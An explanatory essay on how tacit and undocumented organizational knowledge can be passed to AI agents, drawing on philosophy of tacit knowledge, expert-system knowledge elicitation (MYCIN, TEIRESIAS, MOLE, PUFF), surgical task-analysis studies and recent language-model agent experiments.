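# Transferring tacit organizational knowledge to AI agents: what expert systems and knowledge management teach

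## What tacit knowledge is and what an agent lacks without it

Tacit knowledge is what a person can do or recognize but cannot fully put into words. Riding a bicycle is the standard example. The term comes from the philosopher Michael Polanyi, and it has been common in management writing since the mid-1990s because organizations depend on experienced staff whose skill no manual contains. The subject matters again now that companies give work to AI agents, which are language models that carry out multi-step tasks using tools such as files, databases and messages. An agent starts with what it learned in training and what its operators supply. It lacks whatever else the staff know until somebody finds a way to pass it on.

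At a hypothetical water plant, the manual's instruction for one pump is to restart it once its alarm clears. A veteran operator has learned that on cold mornings the alarm light goes out while the fault remains, so she calls maintenance before restarting the pump. A new operator or an agent with only the manual would just restart it.

### Knowing how and knowing that

In *Knowing How and Knowing That*, Ryle (1946) distinguished knowing facts from being able to do things well, and argued that no number of facts amounts to an ability. In his example, a strong chess player tells a weak one every rule and tactical maxim he can think of. The weak player memorizes them all but may still play badly, because he does not see which maxim fits the position or cannot apply the one that does.

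An extra rule about when to use the other rules would not supply what he lacks, Ryle argues, because choosing and applying that rule is itself something a person does well or badly. It would therefore require yet another rule, and the regress would never end. If every intelligent act had to begin with considering a rule intelligently, no intelligent act could ever begin. At some point, a person must have an ability to apply rules that is not itself a rule.

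Ryle saw a use for rules. In his account, skilled practice comes first, observers extract principles from it, and the principles then help learners. He wrote that they belong in "manuals for novices". He also noticed that a person may know how to act and still advise others badly, because giving advice takes separate skills of abstraction and expression. Philosophers continue to argue over whether knowing-how is a distinct type of knowledge, and Snowdon's *Knowing How and Knowing That*, a later address with the same title as Ryle's, questions the idea. Whichever side is right, the chess case still shows that someone can have the rule and misapply it.

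In *Tacit Knowing*, Polanyi (1962) explained why skilled people have so much trouble reporting what they know. He distinguished focal awareness, attending to a thing itself, from subsidiary awareness, relying on a thing while attending to something else. A cyclist attends to the road while relying on many small movements of balance. If she turns her full attention to those movements, she can no longer ride properly. Perception works the same way. People recognize a familiar face at a glance, although any description they could give would fit millions of others, and medical students who have learned the textbook symptoms must still learn to recognize the disease at the bedside. Polanyi summed this up as "we can know more than we can tell", his best-known remark, in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966).

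Filming a skill and writing down its parts does not capture all of it. Polanyi agreed that scientists can identify some of the movements and that this helps in training, but a learner who has practised every fragment must still find the knack of coordinating them. Even a rule that is correct and looks complete may not help. Tsoukas (2002), in *Do we really understand tacit knowledge?*, quotes Polanyi's rule for staying on a bicycle, which nobody applies while riding: for a given angle of imbalance, the curvature of each turn is inversely proportional to the square of the speed.

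Tsoukas, an organization theorist, also borrows Polanyi's example of a map. A map's user has to work out where she is standing and match the marks on paper to the streets around her. Applying any written rule takes similar work. If the veteran wrote "on cold mornings, call maintenance first", the reader would still have to decide whether this morning is cold in the sense the veteran meant.

### Undocumented knowledge and tacit knowledge

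The sociologist Harry Collins, who had studied how scientists learned to build a new type of laser, came to think that the word "tacit" covered several different things. His *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* divides tacit knowledge into relational, somatic and collective kinds. Somatic tacit knowledge is the ability to do something with the body without being able to describe how, such as balancing on a bicycle. Collective tacit knowledge rests on the standards of a group. Collins illustrates this in *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, a reply to reviewers, by arguing that machines can take over much of a master baker's work, but not the judgment of how far a loaf may vary and still be acceptable.

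Relational tacit knowledge is, in Collins's phrase, tacit "for no deep reason". Someone is keeping a secret, or the expert does not realize that the newcomer needs to be told. Much of what the laser builders passed on in person was of this sort. Collins holds that people could in principle make relational and somatic knowledge explicit, but he sees no way to do the same for collective knowledge with what anyone understands today. The three kinds are easy to confuse because they usually occur together and feel alike to a learner, who in every case has to spend time with someone who already knows.

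Relational knowledge is close to undocumented knowledge, which a person could state if asked but nobody has written down. It can be hard to elicit because the interviewer has to find the right question and the expert may not realize that the fact is worth mentioning. Once the expert has stated it, though, it can be written down in a sentence. Many reported successes in capturing tacit knowledge involve only undocumented knowledge.

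The veteran at the water plant has both undocumented and tacit knowledge. No document records that this pump's alarm clears falsely in the cold, or that the right response is to call maintenance first. She could dictate this in ten seconds, and a notice taped to the control panel would preserve it. Her tacit knowledge is how she recognizes a bad morning. She hears a certain pitch in the motor or feels a faint vibration in the handrail, and she distrusts the cleared alarm even though the temperature is above freezing. She acts on such signs reliably but can name only some of them. The crew hold other knowledge collectively, such as how long a pump may stand idle before the delay counts as a failure, or when an experienced operator may set the manual aside without asking a supervisor. A new hire picks this up by working there.

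A coding agent can have all the relevant source code and still lack a project's unwritten conventions. In *PRAXIS*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave an agent tasks from specialized software projects, and it solved 19.1% of them at the first attempt. Giving it the source code of every component the correct solution depended on raised the success rate to only about 23%. In one task, the agent had to set up a document-search engine. The project wrapped every search query in a fixed template before converting it into numbers for comparison, so the stored documents needed the same template, but this requirement wasn't written in any file. The agent left out the template and a registration step that other parts of the program relied on. Its code ran without error but failed every test, and its recorded reasoning showed no sign that it had looked for the missing conventions.

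That experiment used DeepSeek-V3.2, which is well behind the best models of late 2026, so the percentages are a poor guide to current agents. How the model failed is more instructive. At the water plant, too, the alarm is clear, the manual's rule applies, and nothing in view prompts a question.

Most of the missing conventions that Jiang and colleagues call tacit look merely undocumented. A developer on the project could state the template rule in one sentence, and the researchers' own remedy also suggests that the conventions can be put into words. The researchers had the agent practise by rewriting functions from the project, compared its versions with the real ones, and stored the lessons as short text entries that appear when the agent works on the relevant code. This beat the best competing method by 16.7% in relative terms.

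In *Hivemind*, Sundaresan (2026) uses the term "tacit knowledge" more carefully. He proposes a system in which employees' AI assistants query one another's memories of past work, and he claims it can capture only relational knowledge, not bodily skill or collective knowledge. He describes the assistants as storing only the "residues" of experience that surface while someone works with an AI. He has built a prototype but has not yet measured any benefit to a company.

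### Whether tacit knowledge converts into explicit knowledge

Managers wanted a method for getting at what their staff knew, and the most influential one came from Japan. *A Dynamic Theory of Organizational Knowledge Creation* (Nonaka, 1994) described four ways knowledge moves between people and between tacit and explicit forms. Nonaka and Hirotaka Takeuchi made them famous in a book the following year. Socialization passes tacit knowledge from one person to another through shared experience, as when an apprentice watches and imitates. Externalization turns tacit knowledge into explicit concepts, often through metaphor. Combination merges explicit knowledge from several sources, and internalization turns explicit knowledge back into tacit skill through practice. In this theory, an organization creates knowledge by cycling through all four.

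Nonaka and Takeuchi's main example was a home bread-making machine that the electronics company Matsushita launched in 1987. An early prototype's bread fell short of the design team's standards, so Ikuko Tanaka, a software developer, apprenticed herself to the head baker of an Osaka hotel and learned to knead by imitation and repeated failure. She described the baker's technique as a "twisting stretch". The engineers, who also had to go to the hotel and handle dough, added ribs inside the case to hold the dough back as the propeller turned. After a year of trial and error, the machine reproduced the baker's stretch. Nonaka and Takeuchi saw this as the baker's tacit knowledge becoming explicit.

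Tsoukas denies that tacit knowledge is explicit knowledge nobody has written down yet. He follows Polanyi, who held that a skill works because the skilled person relies on its particulars while attending to the task. To describe those particulars, Tanaka has to attend to them, and thinking about kneading is a different activity from kneading. She can state the technical part of the skill, but the rest shows only in the bread she makes. Tsoukas still sees a use for talking about skills, because remarks such as "look at this" can draw a practitioner's attention to something she had overlooked. He reads "twisting stretch" as a remark of that kind. In *Conceptualizing knowledge creation*, Gourlay similarly objects that Nonaka's framework leaves out inherently tacit knowledge.

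In reply, Nonaka and von Krogh (2009), in *Tacit Knowledge and Knowledge Conversion*, placed tacit and explicit knowledge on a continuum. They argued that some knowledge does move along it, because some of what scientists learn by handling instruments must end up in published science. But they conceded that no language, drawing or manual can represent embodied knowledge, which lies at the tacit end. Both sides therefore accept that some knowledge can't be put on paper. They disagree about whether the part that can is the expert's own knowledge in another form or something new that people made with her help.

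An engineer can leave that question open. The bread machine reproduced one movement well enough to become a commercial product, without the baker's judgment of a loaf. The argument has since carried over into AI research. *Unveiling the Unspoken* (Khalili and Jahanbakht, 2025) maps 126 publications on extracting and managing tacit knowledge with AI, and it too rejects the picture of tacit knowing as "latent explicitness" waiting to be extracted. The review charts topics and citations but does not assess whether the methods worked.

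### Expert systems, agents and operational judgment

An expert system is a program that reaches conclusions by applying encoded expert knowledge, usually as if-then rules. MYCIN, which Edward Shortliffe and others built at Stanford in the 1970s, diagnosed infections and recommended drugs in this way. According to Buchanan in *Expert Systems*, the main design principle is to keep the specialized knowledge separate from the general reasoning methods that use it. The store of facts and rules is called the knowledge base. For the pump, one rule might be "if the alarm has cleared and the morning is cold, then call maintenance before restarting". A knowledge engineer fills the knowledge base by elicitation, which is any method of getting an expert's knowledge into words or another recordable form. This work was so slow that it became known as the "knowledge acquisition bottleneck". Buchanan listed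 the approaching retirement of an organization's best specialist as one good reason to build an expert system.

Nobody has to turn the veteran's advice into formal rules for an agent, because a language model takes ordinary prose as input. The software around the model, called its harness, gives it tools, files and instructions. A context file, such as AGENTS.md, is a text file that the agent reads when it starts work on a project. The warning about the pump would take up one line. A skill is a folder of instructions, examples and scripts that the agent loads for one kind of task, such as restarting equipment. Retrieval means searching a store of documents during a task and adding the results to the model's input. For example, a search might find last winter's repair reports.

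All of these give the agent text, and Ryle's chess player played badly despite having plenty of it. Fine-tuning trains a model further on examples or scores from a particular domain, which changes its weights, the numerical settings that determine its output. This is closer to practice than to instruction. But Ryle separated drill, which produces blind habit, from training that leaves a person able to judge and correct her own performance, and we can only find out which of the two a round of fine-tuning resembles by testing the model.

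An agent with a messaging tool can send a colleague a question, so *Knowledge Activation* (2026) goes too far when it says that agents cannot seek clarification through conversation. The paper gives this as one reason for its proposal to make skills the basic unit of institutional knowledge for agents. The coding agent in Jiang and colleagues' experiment had a different problem, because it showed no sign of having any questions to ask.

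Operational judgment is deciding well in a particular case when written rules don't cover it, conflict or should not be followed, including when to stop and ask. Suppose the veteran's warning is now in the context file, and the agent calls maintenance on every freezing morning. One morning is mild after a night of hard frost. The alarm clears and the air is too warm for the warning to apply, but the pump housing is still iced. Another morning is cold, maintenance does not answer, and the tank that the pump drains is close to overflowing. The veteran could use the sound of the motor and the crew's sense of how much risk is acceptable, while the agent would have the manual, one line of warning, and whatever sensors and message channels its harness provides.

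## How knowledge engineers drew rules out of experts

Edward Feigenbaum, the Stanford computer scientist who popularized the term "knowledge engineering", regarded knowledge acquisition as the critical bottleneck in building expert systems. In 1980 he defined knowledge engineering as reducing a large body of knowledge to a precise set of facts and rules, according to Gaines's *Designing Expert Systems for Usability*.

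Stanford programmers had run into the bottleneck in the 1960s with DENDRAL, a program that worked out the structure of organic molecules. They wrote facts such as the atomic weight of carbon into the code, so whenever a test case involved an element they had left out, someone had to rewrite a function. *Knowledge Engineering*, a chapter by members of the MYCIN team, describes how the programmers moved such facts into a separate store that was easy to edit. The same separation in MYCIN made acquiring knowledge easier, but less so than the team had hoped, because editing was not the hardest part of the process.

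The engineer first had to help the expert decide which concepts mattered and how they fitted together, and this was the hardest part. The engineer knew far less about the subject, and experts tend to speak to novices in a simplified vocabulary that is too coarse for solving difficult problems. The two had to develop a more precise vocabulary together before they could write many useful rules.

### A working session

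Once they had a vocabulary, the expert and the engineer repeated a cycle in which the expert proposed a rule and the engineer entered it. In an example from 1974, the rule was that a rod-shaped bacterium found in a patient's blood is probably a *Bacteroides* if it is gram-negative (a result of a standard staining test), grows without oxygen and probably entered through the gut. The user typed this in near-ordinary English and, when prompted, rated its certainty as 9 on a scale of 1 to 10. The program then printed the rule as stored, with "gram negative rod" split into one condition for the stain and another for the shape, and the user approved it.

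Next the engineer reran old cases, since a new rule could break conclusions that had been correct, and took any problems back to the expert. If the program still handled the old cases correctly, the expert tried new ones until it made a mistake, and they used that error to start the next rule. They stopped once the program had handled a substantial number of new cases without trouble. The team found this process effective but slow, and wrote software to run the old cases overnight and record every change in the program's advice.

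The team had assumed that an expert could write each rule without looking at the others, but some experts wanted to see similar rules first, mainly because they had trouble choosing the certainty number. A doctor might be sure that one clue was stronger than a second and weaker than a third, but not know whether to give it a 0.6 or a 0.8. The team had also assumed that experts could ignore how the program combined rules and certainties, but sometimes an expert had to understand this to see what a new rule would do.

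### Methods of elicitation

The simplest method is the structured interview, where the engineer asks a prepared list of questions. Campbell, Tirapelle and colleagues (2011), in *The Effectiveness of a Cognitive Task Analysis Informed Curriculum to Increase Self-Efficacy*, used one to study open cricothyrotomy, an emergency operation that opens an airway through the front of the neck. They interviewed six trauma surgeons separately about the goal, the equipment, the main steps, the reasons for and against operating, and when to choose each option at every decision. Each surgeon corrected a written version of their own account. The researchers then merged the six accounts and sent the merged version back to the surgeons.

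The interview yields an orderly procedure with its decision points marked, but it can miss whatever the interviewer does not think to ask about. *Knowledge Elicitation Tool Classification* adds that experts may not remember exactly how they do a task that has become automatic.

Thinking aloud depends less on the engineer's questions. The expert does a real or simulated task while saying whatever comes to mind, and the engineer analyzes the recording. The recording shows the order in which the expert notices and considers things, which people often tidy up when they describe their work afterwards. Psychologists disagreed about the method's value. Gaines cites reviews by Lisanne Bainbridge, who found no necessary correlation between what people report and what goes on in their minds, and noted that many of her colleagues thought verbal data useless.

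Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon defended the method within limits, arguing that people can reliably report what is in their attention at the time, as long as nobody asks them to explain or justify it. Their defense does not refute Polanyi's point, because it does not cover what a skilled person relies on without attending to it. The veteran at the water plant might say "that sounds wrong" as the motor starts, and the recording would show when she noticed the fault but not what she heard.

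In the critical decision method, the interviewer asks for a difficult incident that the expert handled personally and goes through it with her several times. The first pass establishes what happened, and later ones fix the timeline and the turning points. The interviewer then asks about each decision: what the expert saw or heard, what else she considered, and what a less experienced person might have done. This brings out cues and exceptions that a request for general rules would not. However, the method relies on the expert's memory, and it can miss skills that leave no memorable incident, such as preventing the same fault every winter for twenty years.

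Video can help experts remember what they do. In *Dissecting cardiac surgery*, nine experts watched clips of coronary bypass operations during interviews, which yielded 137 distinct items, including 33 decision points and 43 pitfalls. These figures count only what the experts said, so they don't show how much the experts left out.

Repertory grids, which come from George Kelly's clinical psychology, draw out the distinctions an expert makes instead of asking for rules. Gaines describes a session with KITTEN, a program he helped develop. The screen shows a manager three of his subordinates, picked at random, and he has to name a way they differ. He enters "need supervision" and "don't need supervision", then places the rest of his staff on a scale between the two. If two of his distinctions sort people nearly the same way, the program suggests adding someone whom the two would place differently.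 If two people look alike on every scale, it prompts him for a new distinction. Software then derives rules from the ratings.

The manager ends up with distinctions in his own vocabulary, some of which he might never have mentioned in an interview. Gaines reports John Boose's findings that a similar tool suited diagnosis and classification better than design or planning, and had difficulty with causal and strategic knowledge. The grid also records where the manager places each person, but not how he knows where they belong. If he recognizes an employee who needs supervision by some quality in her questions, the grid will not include that quality unless he names it as a distinction.

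### Tools that learned from wrong answers

Researchers also tried to automate part of the engineer's job. TEIRESIAS, an addition to MYCIN, helped doctors correct MYCIN's rules themselves, starting from a case it had got wrong. In a session that Gaines reproduces, MYCIN had listed two bacteria as the likely cause of a blood infection. The clinician replied that one of them, *Pseudomonas*, did not belong and that two others were missing. TEIRESIAS displayed the rule behind the *Pseudomonas* conclusion, which applied only when the bacterium's wider family was unknown. The clinician accepted the rule but thought MYCIN should have been able to work out the family. TEIRESIAS then listed the rules that could have done so, marking the condition that had blocked each one. The clinician found no fault with these either, which meant that a rule was missing, and TEIRESIAS prompted the clinician to supply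 it.

This worked because a specific error focuses an expert's attention far better than a general request for knowledge. But it requires a case that exposes the gap and an expert who notices the error. The MYCIN team considered the experiment highly successful, although their collaborating specialists never used the whole of TEIRESIAS routinely.

A later tool's history gives better evidence for starting from errors. In *MOLE*, Eshelman and McDermott describe a 1986 program that questioned experts to build diagnostic systems. Its predecessor, MORE, scanned the knowledge base for places where something might be missing. When its builders applied it to faults in a steel rolling mill, it flagged eighteen places that might need a distinguishing feature, and the expert could supply a feature for only one of them. MORE could not determine whether the other features did not exist or the expert could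 not think of them.

MOLE mostly asked such questions after it had made a wrong diagnosis. Suppose steel is leaving the mill too narrow. A worn roll could be the cause, but it usually makes another part, the looper roll, oscillate, and the looper roll is not oscillating. MOLE therefore rules out the worn roll and diagnoses excessive tension. If the expert thinks the roll could still be worn, MOLE asks whether some background condition might explain the missing oscillation. The expert may then remember that worn rolls do not usually cause oscillation when the alloy is soft. The veteran's warning about the pump is also an exception to a sound rule, and people tend to remember exceptions when the rule has just failed.

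Eshelman and McDermott also stopped asking experts for numerical weights. MORE had required these weights, and experts had often assigned them ad hoc. MOLE set default weights, for instance by dividing a symptom's support equally among its possible causes, and adjusted them after errors. The approach suits problems in which an expert can list the possible faults beforehand and later say which one was present. This includes much of machine diagnosis, but not deciding how much risk to accept when a tank is about to overflow.

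### What experts leave out

In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people often give inaccurate accounts of why they acted as they did. Gaines, who cites them, lists eight ways in which expertise can be hard to capture, and several concern what experts say rather than what they leave out. An engineer who encodes everything an expert says may encode a rule that does not match the expert's own behavior. The engineer may also encode a habit that makes no difference, such as tapping the alarm panel before a restart, which the expert passes on because she has always done it and the pump has always started.

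Some of the clearest measurements of what experts leave out come from surgery. Clark, Pugh and colleagues (2012), in *The Use of Cognitive Task Analysis to Improve Instructional Descriptions of Procedures*, note that experts in various fields often omit critical information about their judgments and decisions. The usual explanation, which Campbell and colleagues also give, is that years of practice make knowledge automatic, so experts can no longer consciously access it.

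*The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (2014) measured this for the same neck operation. The researchers filmed three experts teaching it and later interviewed them. They compared both accounts with a list of 46 steps that they drew up with help from three more surgeons. While teaching, the experts left out on average 71% of the 14 items of clinical knowledge, 51% of the 27 actions and 73% of the five decisions. They explained how to perform an action only 13% of the time. In the interviews, they described 44% of the steps without prompting and 66% once the interviewer probed.

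The percentage for decisions is rough, since it rests on three people and five steps. For anyone planning interviews, the more useful findings are that prompting improved the results and that a third of the list was still missing afterwards, so one expert is not enough even with a skilled interviewer.

The reference list came from surgeons' accounts, so it includes only steps that at least one surgeon managed to state. The researchers therefore measured how much undocumented knowledge an expert forgets to mention. Their percentages don't cover knowledge that none of the surgeons could put into words, such as how the tissue feels when the incision is in the right place.

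Recovering the omitted steps seems to help learners. Campbell and colleagues randomly assigned 26 medical students and surgical trainees to ordinary teaching or to teaching based on the team's six interviews. Surgeons who did not know the group assignments then scored each participant operating on a model. The group taught from the interviews averaged 17.75 points out of 19, against 15.14 for the others. The groups did not differ significantly on a written test of knowledge.

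That result probably overstates how well the method works. The researchers drew the scoring checklist from the same interviews as the lessons, so one group had studied the list that the judges used. That group's instructor was also one of the surgeons they had interviewed. The trial shows that people can learn elicited steps and carry them out in order on a model, but it did not test what they would do with a patient whose anatomy made the checklist hard to follow.

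Not all expertise is this difficult to elicit. In *The nature of expertise and its elicitation for business expert systems*, D'Agapeyeff drew on the experience of Expertech, a company that built such systems, and thought that AI researchers had generalized too far from hard cases. He suggested that elicitation could be relatively simple, rather difficult or virtually impossible, depending on the expert and the expertise. A credit manager's approval limits are probably easy to elicit, and an organization can check this with little effort by asking.

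### What the engineers overlooked

Knowledge engineers also left things out. In *The construction of work in artificial intelligence* (1993), the anthropologist Diana Forsythe drew on extended fieldwork among people who built expert systems. She found that they used the word "work" selectively, leaving out parts of their own working day. They were just as selective when they studied experts, treating knowledge as something a person could state as rules and paying little attention to what people know through practice or through dealing with colleagues.

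Knowledge engineers said that a system would "fall off the knowledge cliff" when it met a case outside its rules. They considered this a purely technical problem, but Forsythe argued that it also came from their unexamined assumptions about what was worth recording. If she was right, adding rules by the same method would extend a system's coverage while still leaving out the same kinds of knowledge. Fieldwork can show what the engineers ignored, but not how many failures this caused.

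Roy, in *Knowledge versus Knowledge Representation*, thinks that Forsythe looked too narrowly at the engineers and puts more of the blame on the restrictive formats they had to use. An engineer whose software accepts only if-then rules will ask the expert for if-then rules, even when some of the expertise does not fit that form. Language models remove much of this restriction for AI agents, but Forsythe's problem remains. Whatever format the agent can read, nobody will learn how long the crew lets a pump stand idle before worrying unless someone watches them work.

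### Language models as interviewers

A language model can now do the interviewing, which was once the expensive part. In *Leveraging Large Language Models for Tacit Knowledge Discovery in Organizational Contexts*, Zuin, Mastelini and colleagues (2025) built an agent that questions employees to document what each column in a data table means, what type of data it holds and how the columns relate. The agent starts with someone at the bottom of the hierarchy. After each answer, it revises its description, scores it out of 10, lists the gaps and decides whether to continue with the same person or move on. If an employee mentions a colleague who may know more, that colleague goes to the top of the list of people to interview.

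The researchers tested the agent in 864 simulations of companies with 20 to 200 employees, with the language model GPT-4o mini playing every employee. They wrote a full description of a table, gave it to one employee and let the facts about each column spread through the company according to a formula from epidemiology. Most employees ended up with only some of the facts or none.

The main result is a "full-knowledge recall" of 94.9%, meaning that the final report mentioned every column in 820 of the 864 runs. This figure does not measure how much of the description the agent recovered, or whether what it wrote about each column was right. The agent had the column names from the start, so a report could pass this test without explaining any of them.

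Other measures were mixed. A language model compared the agent's descriptions with the originals and rated them 4.37 out of 5 for faithfulness but 2.65 for coherence. The overlap in wording was low, at 0.17 out of 1, although a good paraphrase can also score low on this measure. The agent rated its own work 7.43 out of 10 before it could see the original and 6.75 afterward.

The agent was better at finding employees who had relevant knowledge. In the largest companies it reached the one employee who knew everything in only 14% of runs, but across the simulations reaching that person barely affected how faithful the descriptions were. The agent could assemble an account from people who each knew a part. This would be useful to an organization that does not know whom to ask.

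The experiment by Zuin and colleagues tests whether an agent can recover undocumented knowledge, although they call that knowledge tacit. Every fact a simulated employee knew was written in that employee's instructions. So was the advice on useful variables that the agent's scoring guide calls tacit, which the researchers had generated in words along with the rest of the description. No simulated employee had a skill that had become automatic through years of practice, or could recognize a bad reading without being able to say how. A stronger model might ask better questions and write better reports, but in this setup it would still be collecting knowledge that had already been put into words.

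The researchers have begun using the agent with real employees at Kunumi, the company where they work. They mention better documentation as a preliminary result but give no figures.

Their agent looks for gaps by rereading its own description, much as MORE scanned its knowledge base before questioning the steel expert. Real employees may have as little to say in reply as he did. An interviewing agent could instead attempt the task, as MOLE did, then show the expert where it went wrong and ask what it had missed. Researchers could test this by adapting the surgical study and comparing what the agent learns with a list of the steps and decisions in the work. They would need to build that list partly from recordings of experts on the job, because interviews alone would capture only what the experts managed to say.

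## What rule-based expert systems captured and left out

MYCIN's builders published many of its rules, a blinded test against physicians, and their own account of why no hospital adopted it. Few early expert systems have such a full record of what the interviews and test cases produced. The program began with about 200 rules and had almost 500 by 1978. It often had to recommend drugs before the laboratory had identified the infecting organism.

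### From a rule to a recommendation

In *Details of the Consultation System*, Shortliffe works through a rule for identifying bacteria. If a bacterium is gram-negative, rod-shaped and able to grow in oxygen, it probably belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, a family that includes *E. coli*. The expert gave this rule a certainty factor of 0.8, on a scale from -1 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true).

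The facts also carry certainty factors. Suppose the stain is definite (1.0), the rod shape is fairly clear (0.8) and the growth in oxygen is less clear (0.6). MYCIN takes the lowest of these, 0.6, as its certainty that all the conditions hold. It multiplies that by the rule's own certainty factor, 0.8, and gets 0.48 for the conclusion.

MYCIN applied its rules by backward chaining, starting from a goal and working back to the facts it depended on. The top rule was to recommend drugs if some organism required treatment. To test that condition, the program looked up the relevant rules and found that an organism required treatment if it was causing significant disease. Under another rule, an organism from a normally sterile part of the body was probably significant. No rule could determine where the sample came from, so MYCIN asked the doctor. If she didn't know, the program ignored any rule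 that needed the answer.

Every question MYCIN asked came from a rule, and a doctor could see that rule by typing WHY. Van Melle's *The Structure of the MYCIN System* reproduces a session in which the user types WHY three times and moves up from a detail of how the laboratory handled a blood culture to the choice of which organisms to treat.

The design also meant that MYCIN didn't have to process free text, since most questions needed only a word or two in reply. But a doctor who knew the crucial fact at the outset couldn't enter it until the program prompted for it, whereas a doctor using an agent built on a language model can state it at the start.

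### What the certainty factors hid

Often several rules supported the same conclusion. For two supporting rules, MYCIN combined the certainty factors with this formula:

CF = CF1 + CF2(1 - CF1)

If one rule gives a conclusion 0.6 and another gives it 0.5, the combined value is 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.8. The first rule leaves the conclusion 0.4 short of certainty, which is 1, and the second adds half of that 0.4. The order of the rules doesn't change the result.

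The formula works properly only if the pieces of evidence are independent, meaning that once we know whether the conclusion is true, learning one piece doesn't change how likely the other is. *The Certainty-Factor Model* (Heckerman, 2016) illustrates the problem with news of the Chernobyl disaster. Radio, television and newspaper reports that thousands have died should count for much less once we learn that they all came from one source, but the formula treats them as separate confirmations. At the water plant, one loose bolt might cause both a rough motor sound and a trembling handrail, and a separate rule for each sign would count the bolt twice.

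Weak evidence also adds up quickly. Ten rules with a strength of only 0.2 each bring a conclusion to 0.89.

Heckerman traces such errors to the assumption that a rule holds whatever else is true. If a system has one rule that a ringing burglar alarm means a burglary and another that an earthquake can set off the alarm, a radio report of an earthquake raises its belief in the alarm, and therefore in a burglary. A person would think a burglary less likely after hearing the report, because the earthquake explains the alarm. Adding a rule that earthquakes count against burglary wouldn't help, because it would also apply when no alarm had rung. An accurate system would need a rule for every combination of observations.

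According to *Uncertainty and Evidential Support*, a chapter by members of the MYCIN team, most of the program's certainty factors combined how likely a diagnosis was with how harmful it would be to miss. One rule gave extra weight to *Pseudomonas* in burned patients because that infection is often fatal and resists most common antibiotics. The program therefore captured the experts' sense of acceptable risk, but only as part of a single number. Nobody could tell how much of a 0.7 was probability and how much was caution, so the caution couldn't be adjusted for a patient in different circumstances.

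The MYCIN team knew about these faults but didn't fix most of them because the program's advice was good. MYCIN was fairly tolerant of errors in its numbers because it didn't have to identify a single cause of an infection. In the consultation that van Melle reproduces, it listed four possible organisms and recommended one drug that covered them all.

### The 1979 evaluation

*An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, by Yu, Fagan and colleagues, tested MYCIN on ten difficult cases of meningitis, an infection of the membranes around the brain. A physician who did not know how MYCIN worked picked the patients from a county hospital's records and had to include bacterial, viral, fungal and tuberculous cases. MYCIN, five Stanford specialists in infectious disease, a research fellow, a resident and a medical student each received a written summary of every case and prescribed treatment before the cause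 was known. The researchers added the treatment each patient had actually received.

Eight specialists from other institutions then judged all ten prescriptions for each case, in random order and a uniform format. They did not know that one set came from a computer. They rated each prescription as equivalent to their own, an acceptable alternative, or unacceptable. The table combines the first two ratings.

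| Prescriber | Acceptable ratings, out of 80 | Cases in which most judges accepted the treatment, out of 10 | Cases in which the treatment missed a treatable cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
| Five Stanford specialists | 34 to 50 (mean 55.5%) | 3 to 5 | 0 or 1 each |
| Research fellow | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Treatment actually given | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
| Resident | 36 (45%) | 3 | 1 |
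| Medical student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

MYCIN came first, but only two ratings ahead of the best specialist, and ten cases are too few to rank it against the specialists. It is safer to conclude that on this task MYCIN performed about as well as the specialists and clearly better than a student.

MYCIN's main strength was thoroughness. Five of the seven treatments that missed a treatable cause were for a patient with tuberculous meningitis. Yu and colleagues call a week of headache and other symptoms before admission a subtle clue to that disease. People can forget to consider it, but a program with a rule for it applies the rule every time.

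In the three cases where MYCIN did not win approval from a majority of the judges, it had prescribed penicillin alone. In one of them, four judges would also have prescribed only penicillin, while the other four wanted to add a second drug until the laboratory had identified the organism. The experts themselves disagreed about how much risk to accept while waiting.

In the test, MYCIN also didn't have to examine patients, recognize that they were sick or notice what mattered, as a doctor would, because somebody had already done this and written it down. The test showed that rules could prescribe well from a good description of the patient.

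### Why MYCIN stayed out of hospitals

The team had stopped active work on the program before the results appeared in 1979. *Human Engineering of Medical Expert Systems*, another chapter from the project, gives some reasons that had nothing to do with doctors. Two of the medical experts were leaving Stanford, funding to extend the rules was hard to find, and the researchers had become more interested in fixing the design in a new system.

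MYCIN's developers could have tried it on a ward with little extra effort, but they decided against it because they expected doctors to reject it. Most doctors were already satisfied with how they chose antibiotics. Those who wanted advice would have had to find a free terminal, log on and type in laboratory results that other Stanford computers already held. When the computer was busy, a consultation could take 30 minutes to an hour.

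PUFF, a smaller descendant of MYCIN, avoided most of these obstacles. It interpreted breathing tests for the lung laboratory at Pacific Medical Center in San Francisco. Its builders took MYCIN's reasoning program without the medical knowledge and added 55 rules, drawn mainly from one lung specialist, Robert Fallat. The rules compared a patient's lung volumes and airflow with the values expected for someone of the same age, sex and height. The program used these comparisons to determine whether the patient had, for example, an obstructed airway, and how severe it was. Janice Aikins and colleagues reported in 1983 that the laboratory was using PUFF, with a physician checking each report before signing it.

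The field suited rules because nearly everything the specialist needed was in a fixed set of measurements, and there were few possible conclusions. The laboratory's instruments produced the numbers, so no doctor had to describe the patient to a computer. The laboratory had to write a report on every test, so PUFF saved manual work. A physician who knew the patient could correct a report that made no sense. Few jobs in an organization meet these conditions, but some do, such as checking invoices against a contract.

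### Rules without reasons

In *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, William Clancey reports that MYCIN's rules lacked much of what a student needed. Clancey had joined the project in 1975 and built a tutoring program called GUIDON to teach medical students from the rules, which had seemed like good teaching material because they stated specialists' knowledge in readable English.

His best-known example is MYCIN's rule against prescribing the antibiotic tetracycline to a child under eight. The drug binds to growing bone and teeth and permanently discolors the teeth. The rule didn't include this reason, so MYCIN could apply the rule correctly but could only display it again if a student asked why.

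Many rules also contained reasoning that their form did not show. One rule listed the likely causes of meningitis if the patient was over 17 and an alcoholic. The rule's author had included the age condition so that the program would not ask whether a small child drank, but nothing in the rule distinguished it from medical evidence.

The diagnostic plan was equally hard to see. A doctor considers common causes first, or asks a broad question before a narrow one. MYCIN went through the rules relevant to a question in the order people had entered them. When it did follow a sensible plan, such as establishing that the patient had meningitis before asking which kind, the plan was contained in the order of conditions within the rules, and the program could not explain it.

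Some of this was undocumented knowledge that the rule authors could still supply. Clancey and Letsinger, in *NEOMYCIN*, describe a rebuilt version that stated the diagnostic strategy, the causal links and the facts about diseases separately, which took many hours of questioning them. In other cases there was less to recover, because Clancey found that physicians often could not explain why a rule they followed was correct, or pieced together an explanation so slowly that they plainly had not been using it. The steps between a child's age and the choice of drug are the same for every patient, so an experienced doctor doesn't need to go through them.

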